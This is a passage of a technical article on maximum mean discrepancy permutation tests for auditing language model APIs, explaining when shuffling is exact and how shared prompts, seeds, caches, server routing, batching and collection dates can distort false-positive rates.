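# When permutation tests based on maximum mean discrepancy fail on clustered language model outputs

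## How the MMD permutation test works and when it is exact

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same probability distribution. Auditors of large language models use such tests to compare two models, or one model at two dates, when they can collect outputs but cannot inspect the model itself. A common version measures the distance between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To judge whether the MMD is large, the auditor shuffles outputs between the sets many times and recomputes it after each shuffle. This permutation step keeps the rate of false alarms at or below a chosen level, for any sample size and any distribution of outputs, if the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Outputs that share a prompt, a random seed, a server or an hour of collection can break that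 condition, and the test may then raise too many false alarms or miss real differences.

The test is needed in practice because most people use language models through a company's programming interface (API). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024; published at ICLR 2025) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a provider can quantize a model (store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money), watermark its outputs or finetune it without telling anyone. They treat checking for such changes as a two-sample problem, comparing a set of outputs from a reference model with a set from the API.

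### Kernels, average features and two estimators

Each of the two sets is called an arm. The null hypothesis is that both arms come from the same distribution. A false positive is a rejection of the null when it is true. The level α is the false-positive rate that the auditor will tolerate, often 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when the distributions differ.

Sentences can't be averaged directly, so the method needs a way to represent them with numbers. A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two outputs are and equals the inner product of their features. For example, the Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Its features are 0-or-1 indicators, one for every combination of position and token, such as "token 1 is *the*" and "token 2 is *cat*". The inner product multiplies the two outputs' values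 for each indicator and adds up the results, which gives the number of positions where the outputs agree. The method uses only the kernel values, so the auditor never has to write out the features.

Now average the features over everything model P might produce, and do the same for model Q. The squared MMD is the squared distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

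Here a and a′ are independent outputs from P, and b and b′ are independent outputs from Q. The right-hand side adds the similarity within each model and subtracts twice the similarity across models. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) instead defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in a chosen class, and proves that this equals the same distance when the functions are built from a kernel.

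With finite arms of $n_a$ and $n_b$ outputs there are two usual estimates. The V-statistic plugs in the arms' own average features, and so includes every output's similarity to itself:

$$V=\frac{1}{n_a^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,a_j)+\frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{i,j}k(b_i,b_j)-\frac{2}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

The U-statistic drops the self-pairs and adjusts the divisors:

$$U=\frac{1}{n_a(n_a-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(a_i,a_j)+\frac{1}{n_b(n_b-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(b_i,b_j)-\frac{2}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

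Suppose the reference arm contains the outputs $a_1$ = "the cat sat" and $a_2$ = "the cat ran", and the test arm contains $b_1$ = "the dog sat" and $b_2$ = "a dog slept". Under the Hamming kernel, each output has a kernel value of 3 with itself. Within the arms, the kernel value is 2 for $a_1,a_2$ and 1 for $b_1,b_2$. Across the arms, it is 2 for $a_1,b_1$, 1 for $a_2,b_1$, and 0 for both pairs involving $b_2$, so the average across the arms is 3/4.

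For the U-statistic, the within-arm averages are 2 and 1, so U = 2 + 1 − 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The V-statistic also includes self-pairs, so the within-arm averages become (3 + 3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.5 and (3 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, and V = 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 3. Computing V from the features gives the same value. The two arms' feature averages differ by 1 on "token 2 is *cat*" and on "token 2 is *dog*", and by one half on four other indicators, and the squares of these differences sum to 3.

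V is a squared length, so it can never be negative, and it overestimates the squared MMD on average. When both arms consist of independent draws from one distribution, the true MMD is zero, but V averages $(1/n_a+1/n_b)$ times the variance of the features. U averages the true squared MMD, so in this case it must sometimes fall below zero. In a permutation test with arms of equal size, U and V give the same p-value. Shuffling leaves the total similarity over all pairs unchanged, so a shuffle that adds similarity within the arms removes the same amount between them. Both U and V rise with the within-arm total, so they rank every shuffle identically. With unequal arms they can disagree a little.

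The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues prove that for some kernels, which they call characteristic, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Hamming kernel is not characteristic, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, a model that answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability has zero Hamming MMD from a model that answers "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. This limits the test's power but does not affect its false-positive rate, which depends on the shuffling.

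### The permutation algorithm

The auditor can't interpret a value of 1.5 without knowing what values occur when the arms do not differ, and those depend on the unknown distribution of outputs. Gretton and colleagues offer thresholds from general probability bounds, which are valid but conservative, and from large-sample approximations. A permutation test needs neither the bounds nor the approximations. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) traces one version of the idea to a thought experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, with the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. If the two populations are alike, the difference in average height should not stand out from the differences that appear after shuffling all 200 men between the groups.

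With the MMD in place of the difference in heights, the procedure is this:

1. Compute the statistic T (U or V) on the arms as collected.
2. Pool all the outputs, shuffle them, and deal the first $n_a$ to the reference arm and the rest to the test arm.
3. Recompute the statistic on the dealt arms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled statistics.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T) / (B + 1), and reject the null if p ≤ α.

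Step 2 as written is naive permutation, which shuffles individual outputs regardless of the prompt, seed or hour they came from. The test needs modest compute because the auditor scores every pair of outputs once and each shuffle only regroups those scores.

The four outputs above can be assigned two to each arm in only six ways. These assignments form pairs with the same statistic, because swapping the arms leaves it unchanged.

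| Outputs dealt together | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1,a_2$ and $b_1,b_2$ (as collected) | 1.5 | 3 |
| $a_1,b_1$ and $a_2,b_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $a_1,b_2$ and $a_2,b_1$ | −1.5 | 1 |

The observed arrangement has the highest value and accounts for two of the six possible assignments, so enumerating all six gives p = 2/6 = 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with two observations per arm, which is one reason an audit needs far larger arms.

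The 1 in the numerator counts the observed arrangement among the possible ones. Software often leaves it out and reports the plain proportion of shuffled statistics that reach T. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that, with B shuffles and a continuous statistic, the plain proportion gives a false-positive rate of (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. At B = 100 and α = 0.05, the rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. The permutation algorithm in *Model Equality Testing* uses the plain proportion. The excess is small for a single test, but an auditor who runs thousands of tests with very strict thresholds would get p-values of exactly zero from models that had not changed.

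### Why the test is exact

The guarantee has a short proof that goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives two versions of it. Let X be the pooled data in order, with the reference arm first. Let G be a finite group of rearrangements, which means that G contains the rearrangement that changes nothing and the reverse of each of its members, and that applying one member after another always gives a member of G. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the rearranged data gX have the same distribution as X for every g in G. Define p(X) as the share of g in G for which T(gX) ≥ T(X).

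For any dataset x, we can list the values T(gx) for all g in G. If we instead apply every member of G to a rearranged dataset hx, with h in G, we get the same list in a different order because G is a group. So p(hx) is the share of values in that list that are greater than or equal to T(hx).

At most a share α of the rearrangements h can therefore have p(hx) ≤ α. Among those that do, take the one with the lowest statistic. The others have statistics at least as high, and by the definition of p, at most a share α of the statistics in the list are that high.

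Under the null hypothesis, hX has the same distribution as X for every h in G, so the probability that p(hX) ≤ α equals the probability that p(X) ≤ α. Averaging over all h in G shows that this probability equals the expected share of rearrangements with p(hX) ≤ α. That share never exceeds α, so the false-positive rate is at most α. The proof does not depend on the kernel, the sample size or the shape of the output distribution.

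With 250 outputs in each arm, G has too many shuffles to enumerate, so the algorithm draws B of them at random. The guarantee still holds because, once the list of possible values is fixed, the observed statistic is a random pick from it under the null, and the group property makes each shuffled statistic another independent random pick from the same list. The B + 1 statistics are therefore exchangeable, as Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, and the observed one is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. Hemerik and Goeman stress that the group property is essential, since some natural-looking sets of shuffles lack it and give far too many false positives.

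"Exact" has two senses in this literature. In the looser sense, the false-positive rate stays at or below α at every sample size, with no approximation. In the stricter sense, the rate equals α, which requires that there are no ties and that α is one of the p-value's possible values. *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that the full-permutation p-value is uniform over its possible values when there are no ties, and that ties make the test conservative, meaning it rejects less often than α allows. Ties that arise only from swapping the two groups don't have this effect, since they affect every value equally. With B = 999, 0.05 is a possible p-value, and ties are usually rare enough in long outputs that the two senses nearly coincide.

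### What free shuffling requires

Naive permutation takes G to be all reorderings of the pooled outputs. The condition in the proof then becomes full exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines to mean that $(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ has the same joint distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every permutation σ. Someone who saw the pooled outputs without their labels would then have no reason to think one order more likely than another.

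Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and most accounts of the MMD test justify the shuffle this way, including Choi and Kim (2026) in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*. But the test does not need independence, because dependence is harmless as long as it is the same among all the outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that are both 0 with probability 1/8, both 1 with probability 1/8, and take each of the two mixed values with probability 3/8. The variables are dependent because they tend to disagree, yet swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

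The test is not guaranteed to be exact just because each output has the same marginal distribution. For example, a model might always answer "yes" to half of all prompts and "no" to the other half. An auditor compares this model with itself, using one randomly chosen prompt for the reference arm and another for the test arm, and takes two outputs from each. Every output is "yes" with probability one half. But outputs within an arm always agree, while outputs in different arms agree only half the time, so swapping the second output with the third would change the joint distribution.

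Half the time, one arm contains two yeses and the other contains two noes. With a kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, only two of the six ways to split the four outputs between the arms give a statistic this large, so p = 1/3. The rest of the time, all four outputs match and p = 1. A test at level 1/3 therefore has a false-positive rate of 1/2, since both arms come from the same model.

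*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) states the null hypothesis of a permutation test as exchangeability. A small p-value should therefore be read as evidence that the pooled outputs are not exchangeable, which could be because the models differ or because of how the auditor collected the outputs. The proof requires slightly less than exchangeable data. Hemerik and Goeman require only that the joint distribution of the statistics T(gX) stay the same when the data are rearranged, so the test can remain valid for a particular statistic under some dependence. An auditor who relies on this weaker condition has to show that it holds for the statistic and data at hand.

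Experimenters can sometimes create the required symmetry themselves by assigning treatments at random, which justifies the reshuffling. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the term "randomization test" for such studies. Fisher's example of Englishmen and Frenchmen involved no random assignment, and neither does a comparison of two models' outputs, since no one assigns outputs to models. In both cases, the justification has to come from how the data were sampled.

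### The sampling model in *Model Equality Testing*

Gao and colleagues chose a sampling model in which the justification holds. Let π be a probability distribution over a list of prompts. For every observation in either arm, the auditor draws a new prompt x from π and then a completion y from the model, and records the pair (x, y). This is the independent-draw layout. The pairs are independent, and if the two models behave alike, they all have the same distribution. Naive permutation of the pairs is therefore exact, provided that nothing else, such as the date of collection, makes some draws dependent on each other. Many completions share a prompt, but the test is still exact because each observation's prompt is drawn independently.

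In the main experiments, π is uniform over 25 prompts. Each prompt consists of 100 characters from Wikipedia, in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian, with an instruction to continue the paragraph. Completions are at most 50 tokens long. The smallest sample is 250 pairs per arm, an average of 10 per prompt, but under this scheme the count for any one prompt varies from arm to arm with a standard deviation of about 3.

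The kernel has two factors. One is 1 if the two pairs have the same prompt and 0 otherwise, which makes it a prompt-matching kernel. The other is the Hamming kernel on the completions. Pairs with different prompts thus contribute nothing, and the squared MMD breaks up into a weighted sum over prompts:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_x \pi(x)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P(\cdot\mid x),\,Q(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

With 25 equally likely prompts this is the average of the per-prompt values divided by 25. (Gao and colleagues write it as the average itself. The constant factor does not affect the test.)

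The reference samples came from Mistral 7B and four versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, all then-current open-weight models run at full precision. The test samples came from the same models after the researchers quantized them to 16, 8 or 4 bits or added a watermark. In these 2024 experiments, with 10 samples per prompt and a significance level of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. Power varied widely. Against 8-bit quantization, it was 100% for Llama-3 70B, 79% for Llama-3 8B and 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, the last barely above the false-positive rate. The test was weak throughout against 16-bit precision, the mildest change.

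The test's power depended heavily on the kernel. On the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts, the Hamming kernel had between 79% and 100% power against the watermark and against 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. A kernel that scores 1 for identical completions and 0 for all others had 4 or 5% power against the same changes. That kernel can in principle detect any difference, but two 50-token completions are almost never identical, so a sample of this size contains almost no matches.

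When the researchers compared completions character by character, as an outside auditor often must, power against 4-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B fell to 38% with 10 samples per prompt but rose to 100% with 50. They ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released.

Gao and colleagues get the headline power figures in their main experiments by simulating the null distribution directly, not by permutation. They draw both arms from the reference model 1,000 times, compute the statistic each time, and compare the observed value with the results. At 250 pairs per arm, this takes half a million draws from the reference model, which is feasible for someone who runs the weights locally but mostly impractical for someone comparing two closed APIs. For that situation they offer permutation, which needs only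 the outputs in the two arms. In an appendix, they repeat several experiments on two of the models with 100 shuffles, and power stays about the same. This comparison is rough because each power estimate uses only 20 simulated trials.

### Two null hypotheses

When outputs depend on prompts, "the two models have the same output distribution" can mean two things. Under the fixed-prompt null, P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test and every output y. Under the prompt-population null, the distributions need only agree after averaging over a population π of prompts, so that $\sum_x \pi(x)P(y\mid x)=\sum_x \pi(x)Q(y\mid x)$ for every output y.

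Suppose the population consists of one medical prompt and one legal prompt, equally common, and that models respond with either a stock answer or a stock refusal. Model P refuses the medical prompt 20% of the time and never refuses the legal one. Model Q does the reverse. Both models refuse 10% of the time overall, so the prompt-population null holds exactly, but the fixed-prompt null is false on both prompts. A kernel that compares only the responses gives a squared MMD of zero. Multiplying that kernel by an indicator that equals 1 when the prompts match and 0 otherwise raises the squared MMD to 0.04. On each prompt, the refusal and compliance rates both differ by 0.2, so the squared differences sum to 0.08, and each prompt's sum has weight 1/4.

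The fixed-prompt null implies the prompt-population null if the tested prompts are the entire population. If they are a sample from a larger population, neither null implies the other, since two models can agree on 25 prompts and differ on the next.

Gao and colleagues test the fixed-prompt null, which suits their purpose because a provider that claims to serve Meta's weights should match them on every prompt, not just on average. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot has become more prone to refusing requests in general may care only about the average. The choice of null also determines what the auditor may shuffle. In the independent-draw layout, where every output has a fresh random prompt, outputs without their prompts are exchangeable under the prompt-population null, but prompt-completion pairs are exchangeable only under the fixed-prompt null. Neither statement applies if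 the auditor instead fixes 25 prompts in advance and collects exactly ten outputs per prompt in each arm. Free shuffling can then produce an arm with seven outputs for one prompt and thirteen for another, even though the auditor always collects ten for each.

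## How model outputs come to depend on one another

Most MMD audits collect several outputs for each prompt, which a prompt-matching kernel requires. Whether naive permutation stays exact depends on how the auditor chooses the prompts and on what else the outputs share, such as a seed or a server.

### Three layouts

The tables below show three ways to collect eight outputs per arm. Each number is a count of outputs.

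In the independent-draw layout of *Model Equality Testing*, the counts vary by chance.

| Independent-draw | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Test arm | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In the same-prompt layout, both arms answer the same prompts, with a fixed number of outputs per prompt.

| Same-prompt | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
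|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test arm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the separate-prompt layout, each arm has its own prompts, with several outputs per prompt. An auditor who replaces the prompt list between two audits gets this layout.

| Separate-prompt | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference arm | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Test arm | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

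Two outputs to one prompt usually resemble each other more than outputs to different prompts do. In the independent-draw layout this does no harm. If the models behave alike on every prompt, the n pooled pairs of prompt and output have the joint probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(x_i)\,P(y_i\mid x_i),$$

and reordering the pairs only reorders the factors. This holds for a prompt list of any length.

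Fixing the counts breaks the symmetry. Suppose the auditor puts each prompt to each arm once, using the earlier model that always answers "yes" to one prompt and "no" to another. Each arm then always contains one yes and one no, but free shuffling can put both yeses in the same arm. The shuffled arms therefore tend to differ more than the real ones, and the test rejects too rarely. In the separate-prompt layout, the test rejects too often because each arm's outputs share prompts that the other arm lacks.

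What the auditor treats as random partly determines whether outputs in the same-prompt layout count as dependent. If the prompts are fixed, the outputs can be fully independent, and they fail to be exchangeable only because each prompt has its own output distribution. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, the outputs to each prompt form a cluster. An observer who sees one refusal to a prompt should then consider further refusals to that prompt more likely.

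To draw conclusions about prompts outside the list, an auditor has to treat the listed prompts as a sample. The choice of prompts can greatly affect the result. Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit quantization 11% of the time on average with lists of 25 English Wikipedia prompts, but every time with French prompts. For this reason, they ran their main simulations on ten different lists. An auditor with 250 outputs per arm from a single list may know a lot about its 25 prompts, but still has a sample of only 25 prompts for judging Wikipedia as a whole.

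Drawing prompts at random keeps a naive permutation test exact only if both arms draw from the same list. If each arm has its own list, all the outputs in an arm depend on which prompts that list happened to contain.

### From ten on average to exactly ten

Researchers can easily change Gao and colleagues' average of 10 outputs per prompt to exactly 10. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) compare methods for identifying a model's parent, the model that developers finetuned or quantized to make it. In September 2026 they reran Model Equality Testing as one of the methods, using the same-prompt layout with 25 Wikipedia prompts and 10 outputs for each, or 250 per model.

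The change did not harm their results because they used the MMD itself to rank the candidate parents and reported no p-values from it, although they ran 100 permutations as in the original procedure. The true parent ranked first in 14 of 22 cases. An auditor who copied their collection scheme and then computed a p-value by naive permutation would be using a test whose assumptions the data no longer meet.

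The package that Gao and colleagues released does not protect against this. It takes a prompt number for each output and returns a permutation p-value, but it has no input for whether the number of outputs per prompt in each arm was random or fixed. In its example data, each arm has two outputs for one prompt and one for the other, which could occur in either case.

Fixing the number of outputs per prompt is harmless if the samples used to build the auditor's null distribution have the same fixed number. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the Hamming MMD test to use two outputs per prompt in each arm, and also tried a version with 10. They set the rejection threshold from simulated audits of honest providers rather than by shuffling outputs between the arms, so the simulated arms had the same structure as the real ones.

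Another solution is to shuffle outputs only within a prompt template, which suits the same-prompt layout. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this to test which tool a model calls when several would do the job, using 50 outputs for each of 20 templates in each arm. An auditor can also avoid repeating prompts in the audited arm. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the budget is a number of prompts, and the API returns one output for each call.

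To justify their shuffle, Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that queries are independent given the template. Seeds, caches, servers and batches can all introduce dependence that violates this assumption.

### Seeds

To write text, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler uses pseudo-random numbers to pick one. A seed fixes the sequence of those numbers, which makes a run repeatable.

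Reusing a seed across prompts makes outputs to different prompts within an arm depend on one another. Suppose a model refuses prompt A 20% of the time and prompt B 30% of the time. Suppose also the sampler chooses a refusal whenever its first random number, between 0 and 1, falls below the refusal probability. With separate seeds, the model refuses both prompts 6% of the time. With a shared seed, any number low enough to cause a refusal on A also causes one on B, so the model refuses both 20% of the time.

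When an auditor runs seeds 1 to 10 on each of 25 prompts, the outputs form ten groups of 25, each linked by a shared seed. A prompt-matching kernel ignores pairs of outputs from different prompts, but it does not remove this link, because an unlucky set of seeds can raise an arm's refusal rate on many prompts at once, and the MMD adds up the resulting differences. The link probably weakens over a long output, since the same random numbers are soon used to choose among quite different words.

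Sharing seeds between arms instead links each output in one arm to its counterpart in the other. If the two models are identical and the computation is reproducible, every output has an exact copy in the other arm. The V-statistic is then zero, its lowest possible value, and the test can't reject. If one model is slightly altered, matched outputs may still agree up to the first token where the change in probabilities affects the sampler's choice. The arms then look more alike than two independent samples would. An auditor can make good use of these pairs, but only with a permutation test that swaps outputs only within each pair.

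Seeds can also affect the prompts. Wang and colleagues use a deterministic seed to randomize the order in which each prompt lists the tools, so that a model's preference for the first tool doesn't distort the results. If an auditor used the same seeds in both arms, the prompt for a template's fifth output would list the tools in the same order in each arm. The 50 outputs would then come from up to 50 slightly different prompts, matched across the arms, so they would not be draws from a single distribution.

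These problems are more likely in outputs that the auditor generates locally. Mei and colleagues designed their audit to work without seeds from the endpoint and without assuming that a provider follows the sampling settings in a request. Six of the 36 endpoints that they fully probed did ignore the requested temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens.

### Cached replies

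A provider can save money by storing a reply and returning it when a similar request arrives. Outputs from the same stored reply are copies of a single observation. If an endpoint stored one reply for each of 25 prompts, an arm of 250 outputs would contain only 25 draws from the model. Copies can also appear in both arms if the auditor samples the same endpoint twice and the second arm receives replies stored during the first.

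Gao and colleagues found only two providers that disclosed optimizations affecting the distribution of outputs. One of them, Fireworks AI, reported semantic caching, which generally means matching requests by meaning rather than exact wording. Its Llama-3.1 8B endpoint passed their test on Wikipedia prompts and failed on coding and chat prompts, but their results don't link the failures to the cache. Many services also cache the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt, which is much less of a problem because the tokens are still sampled anew for each output.

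Exact repeats are a useful warning sign when outputs are long and varied, but less so for code. The kernel that counts only identical outputs as similar had almost no power on the Wikipedia prompts, but it detected 4-bit quantization 77% of the time on coding prompts. To do that, it needed the same code to come up repeatedly.

An auditor can introduce duplicates by resampling stored outputs, even if the provider returns none. Gao and colleagues stored up to 15,000 outputs per prompt from each local model and aimed for 250 per prompt from each API. For each test, they drew from these pools with replacement. In an API arm of 250 outputs on 25 prompts, about five pairs would be the same stored output drawn twice. That is only 0.4% of the pairs that share a prompt, so the effect on a single test should be small. But they judged each endpoint by its average rejection rate over ten such samples.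 All ten came from the same pool, so they can't be used to measure how much the result would change with new queries to the provider.

### Servers and sessions

Large providers spread requests over many machines. If the machines behave differently, outputs from the same machine are statistically dependent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes one such case. From August 5, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

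Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after the wrong server had handled one request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Misrouting was therefore not independent across requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and some were affected much more severely than others.

Sticky routing makes the number of outputs from the wrong servers vary more between samples. If an auditor collects 250 outputs at the 16% rate, the expected number from the wrong servers is 40. The standard deviation is about 6 if each request is routed independently, but 29 if the auditor uses ten sessions of 25 requests and every session stays on one type of server. In the second case, two arms from the same endpoint in the same hour could easily have very different shares of degraded outputs. Real routing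 was presumably somewhere between these extremes, and an audit made of unrelated single requests would have been less affected by this than one made of long conversations.

The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and aims for the same quality on all of them. A second bug, in late August, corrupted outputs on only one of these families, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

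An auditor testing a reseller may not be able to tell which outputs belong together. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Eleven of them run on open-source software that can automatically route requests among suppliers and retry failed ones. The services do not document their routing, so a sample of outputs from one of them might contain blocks from different models that the auditor can't identify.

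### Batches

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Horace He and colleagues explain why batch size affects the outputs in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The software that runs a model often changes the order when the batch size changes. The small difference in the total can change which token has the highest probability, and the text after that token may then differ too.

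Batch size can change a model's output even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token and the output should never vary. Researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

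Requests that a server handles at the same moment share a batch size, so their outputs to the same prompt are likely to match. At temperature 0, the sampler adds no randomness, so an arm of 1,000 outputs might contain far fewer than 1,000 independent observations, perhaps only as many as there were changes in server load. At temperature 1, the sampler makes new random choices for every output, and these should usually outweigh the rounding differences between batch sizes.

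Another of Anthropic's three bugs was an exception. It involved a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A burst of requests at an affected batch size would have produced a cluster of poor outputs, with nothing in the prompts to explain it.

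### Time of collection

Outputs collected on the same day share the provider's software, load and faults that day. Gao and colleagues requested one output at a time from each endpoint and aimed to finish within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests stretched some of the collection over several days. They collected Perplexity's Wikipedia outputs for Llama-3 8B on a single day, July 4, 2024, but collected outputs from Groq's Llama-3 70B endpoint on July 4, July 31 and August 2 to 13. If Groq changed anything during those six weeks, its sample mixes outputs from different periods, and outputs from the same period are statistically dependent.

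The prompt can even include the date. A chat template is the standard text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it, and the default template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. Gao and colleagues compared token counts and concluded that the APIs were not using that template, so they left the date out of their local samples. Together AI had switched to the dated template by October 2024. With that template, the model receives slightly different input in two arms collected on different days, even when the users' prompts are the same. Slow changes over time need their own remedies, because the dependence between outputs varies gradually instead of falling into separate groups.

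### Decoding settings

Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how the sampler turns probabilities into text. Their effect on the test depends on whether they vary within the arms or between them.

Suppose an auditor collects half of each arm's outputs at temperature 0.7 and half at 1.0. Each setting is then a stratum, a subgroup present in both arms, and plays the same role as a prompt. If the auditor picks the setting at random for every output, the combinations of prompt, setting and output are independent draws and naive permutation is exact. If the auditor fixes the number of outputs per setting in advance, shuffling freely between arms does not preserve those numbers, just as it does not preserve fixed counts per prompt, but permuting within strata does.

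Suppose the reference arm uses temperature 1.0 and the test arm uses 0.5. The two output distributions differ, so the test should reject. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, comparing temperature 1 with 0.5 or 1.5 gave between 97% and 100% power for three models. No method of shuffling can separate the effect of temperature from that of the model here, because every output in an arm has the same temperature.

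Many auditors would call such a rejection a false alarm, since they want to know whether the provider runs the right model. Wang and colleagues added system prompts, the hidden instructions that providers often put before a user's message, to models without changing their weights. Model Equality Testing rejected 67% of the time, the rank-based test 53%, and the researchers' own test of tool choices 7%. The researchers count all of these rejections as false positives. Under the fixed-prompt null, the rejections are correct whenever the system prompt changed the outputs, but they would not show that the provider had swapped the model.

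An auditor who wants to tolerate such differences needs a broader null hypothesis. Mei and colleagues calibrate their audit on 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, including different temperatures, a default system prompt and penalties on repeated words. In one of their four test settings, omitting the penalties raised the rate at which the audit flagged the model developer's own endpoint from 3.5% to 27%.

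The broader null can greatly reduce the test's power. When the threshold was high enough to accept every honest configuration, the adapted MMD test never detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

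## What shuffling single outputs does to the false-positive rate

Duplication is the simplest form of clustering. In the earlier example, one arm contained "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", the other contained "the dog sat" and "a dog slept", and the test gave V = 3 and p = 1/3. Suppose the auditor receives each of those four outputs twice, perhaps because the provider stores replies. The copies add no information about either model, and V is still 3 because copying leaves the average features unchanged. However, there are now 70 ways to assign the eight outputs to two arms of four, and only the observed arrangement and its mirror image reach 3. The p-value therefore falls to 2/70, or 0.029, and the auditor rejects at the 5% level.

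Outputs to the same prompt are usually similar but not identical, so the distortion is smaller than it would be if they were identical. Its size depends on how similar the outputs are and how many there are per prompt.

### Prompt effects and the kernel intraclass correlation

Let each arm have G prompts and m outputs per prompt. The features of output j to prompt i split into three parts:

$$\phi_{ij}=\mu+u_i+e_{ij}$$

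Here μ is the average over all prompts and outputs. The prompt effect $u_i$ is the difference between μ and the average features of outputs to prompt i, and the residual $e_{ij}$ is whatever else makes this output different. Assume that the prompts are independent draws from one population and that outputs are independent given the prompt. Write $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the average squared lengths of the prompt effects and the residuals, and σ² for their sum, the total variance. The kernel intraclass correlation is the share of that variance that lies between prompts:

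$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

ρ is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the average features, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt but different answers to different prompts.

An auditor can estimate ρ from the kernel values alone. Two outputs to different prompts have only μ in common, two outputs to the same prompt also share $u_i$, and an output shares everything with itself. Averaging the kernel over each type of pair therefore gives

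$$\rho=\frac{k_{\text{same prompt}}-k_{\text{different prompts}}}{k_{\text{self}}-k_{\text{different prompts}}}$$

For example, suppose two outputs agree at 37% of positions when they come from the same prompt and at 10% when they come from different prompts. With a Hamming kernel divided by the output length, ρ = (0.37 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.3.

A prompt-matching kernel is zero for outputs to different prompts, so ρ is the average kernel value between two outputs to the same prompt, divided by the average kernel value of an output with itself. ρ therefore depends on how the auditor stores the text. Zeng and colleagues represented each completion of up to 50 tokens as 1,000 characters, filling the unused positions with a padding value. A 50-token English completion has roughly 200 characters, leaving about 800 positions of padding. If the kernel counts matching padding as agreement, any two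 such outputs to the same prompt match in at least about 80% of positions, and ρ is at least about 0.8. A value that high would greatly distort a p-value from naive permutation.

### The expected statistic in each layout

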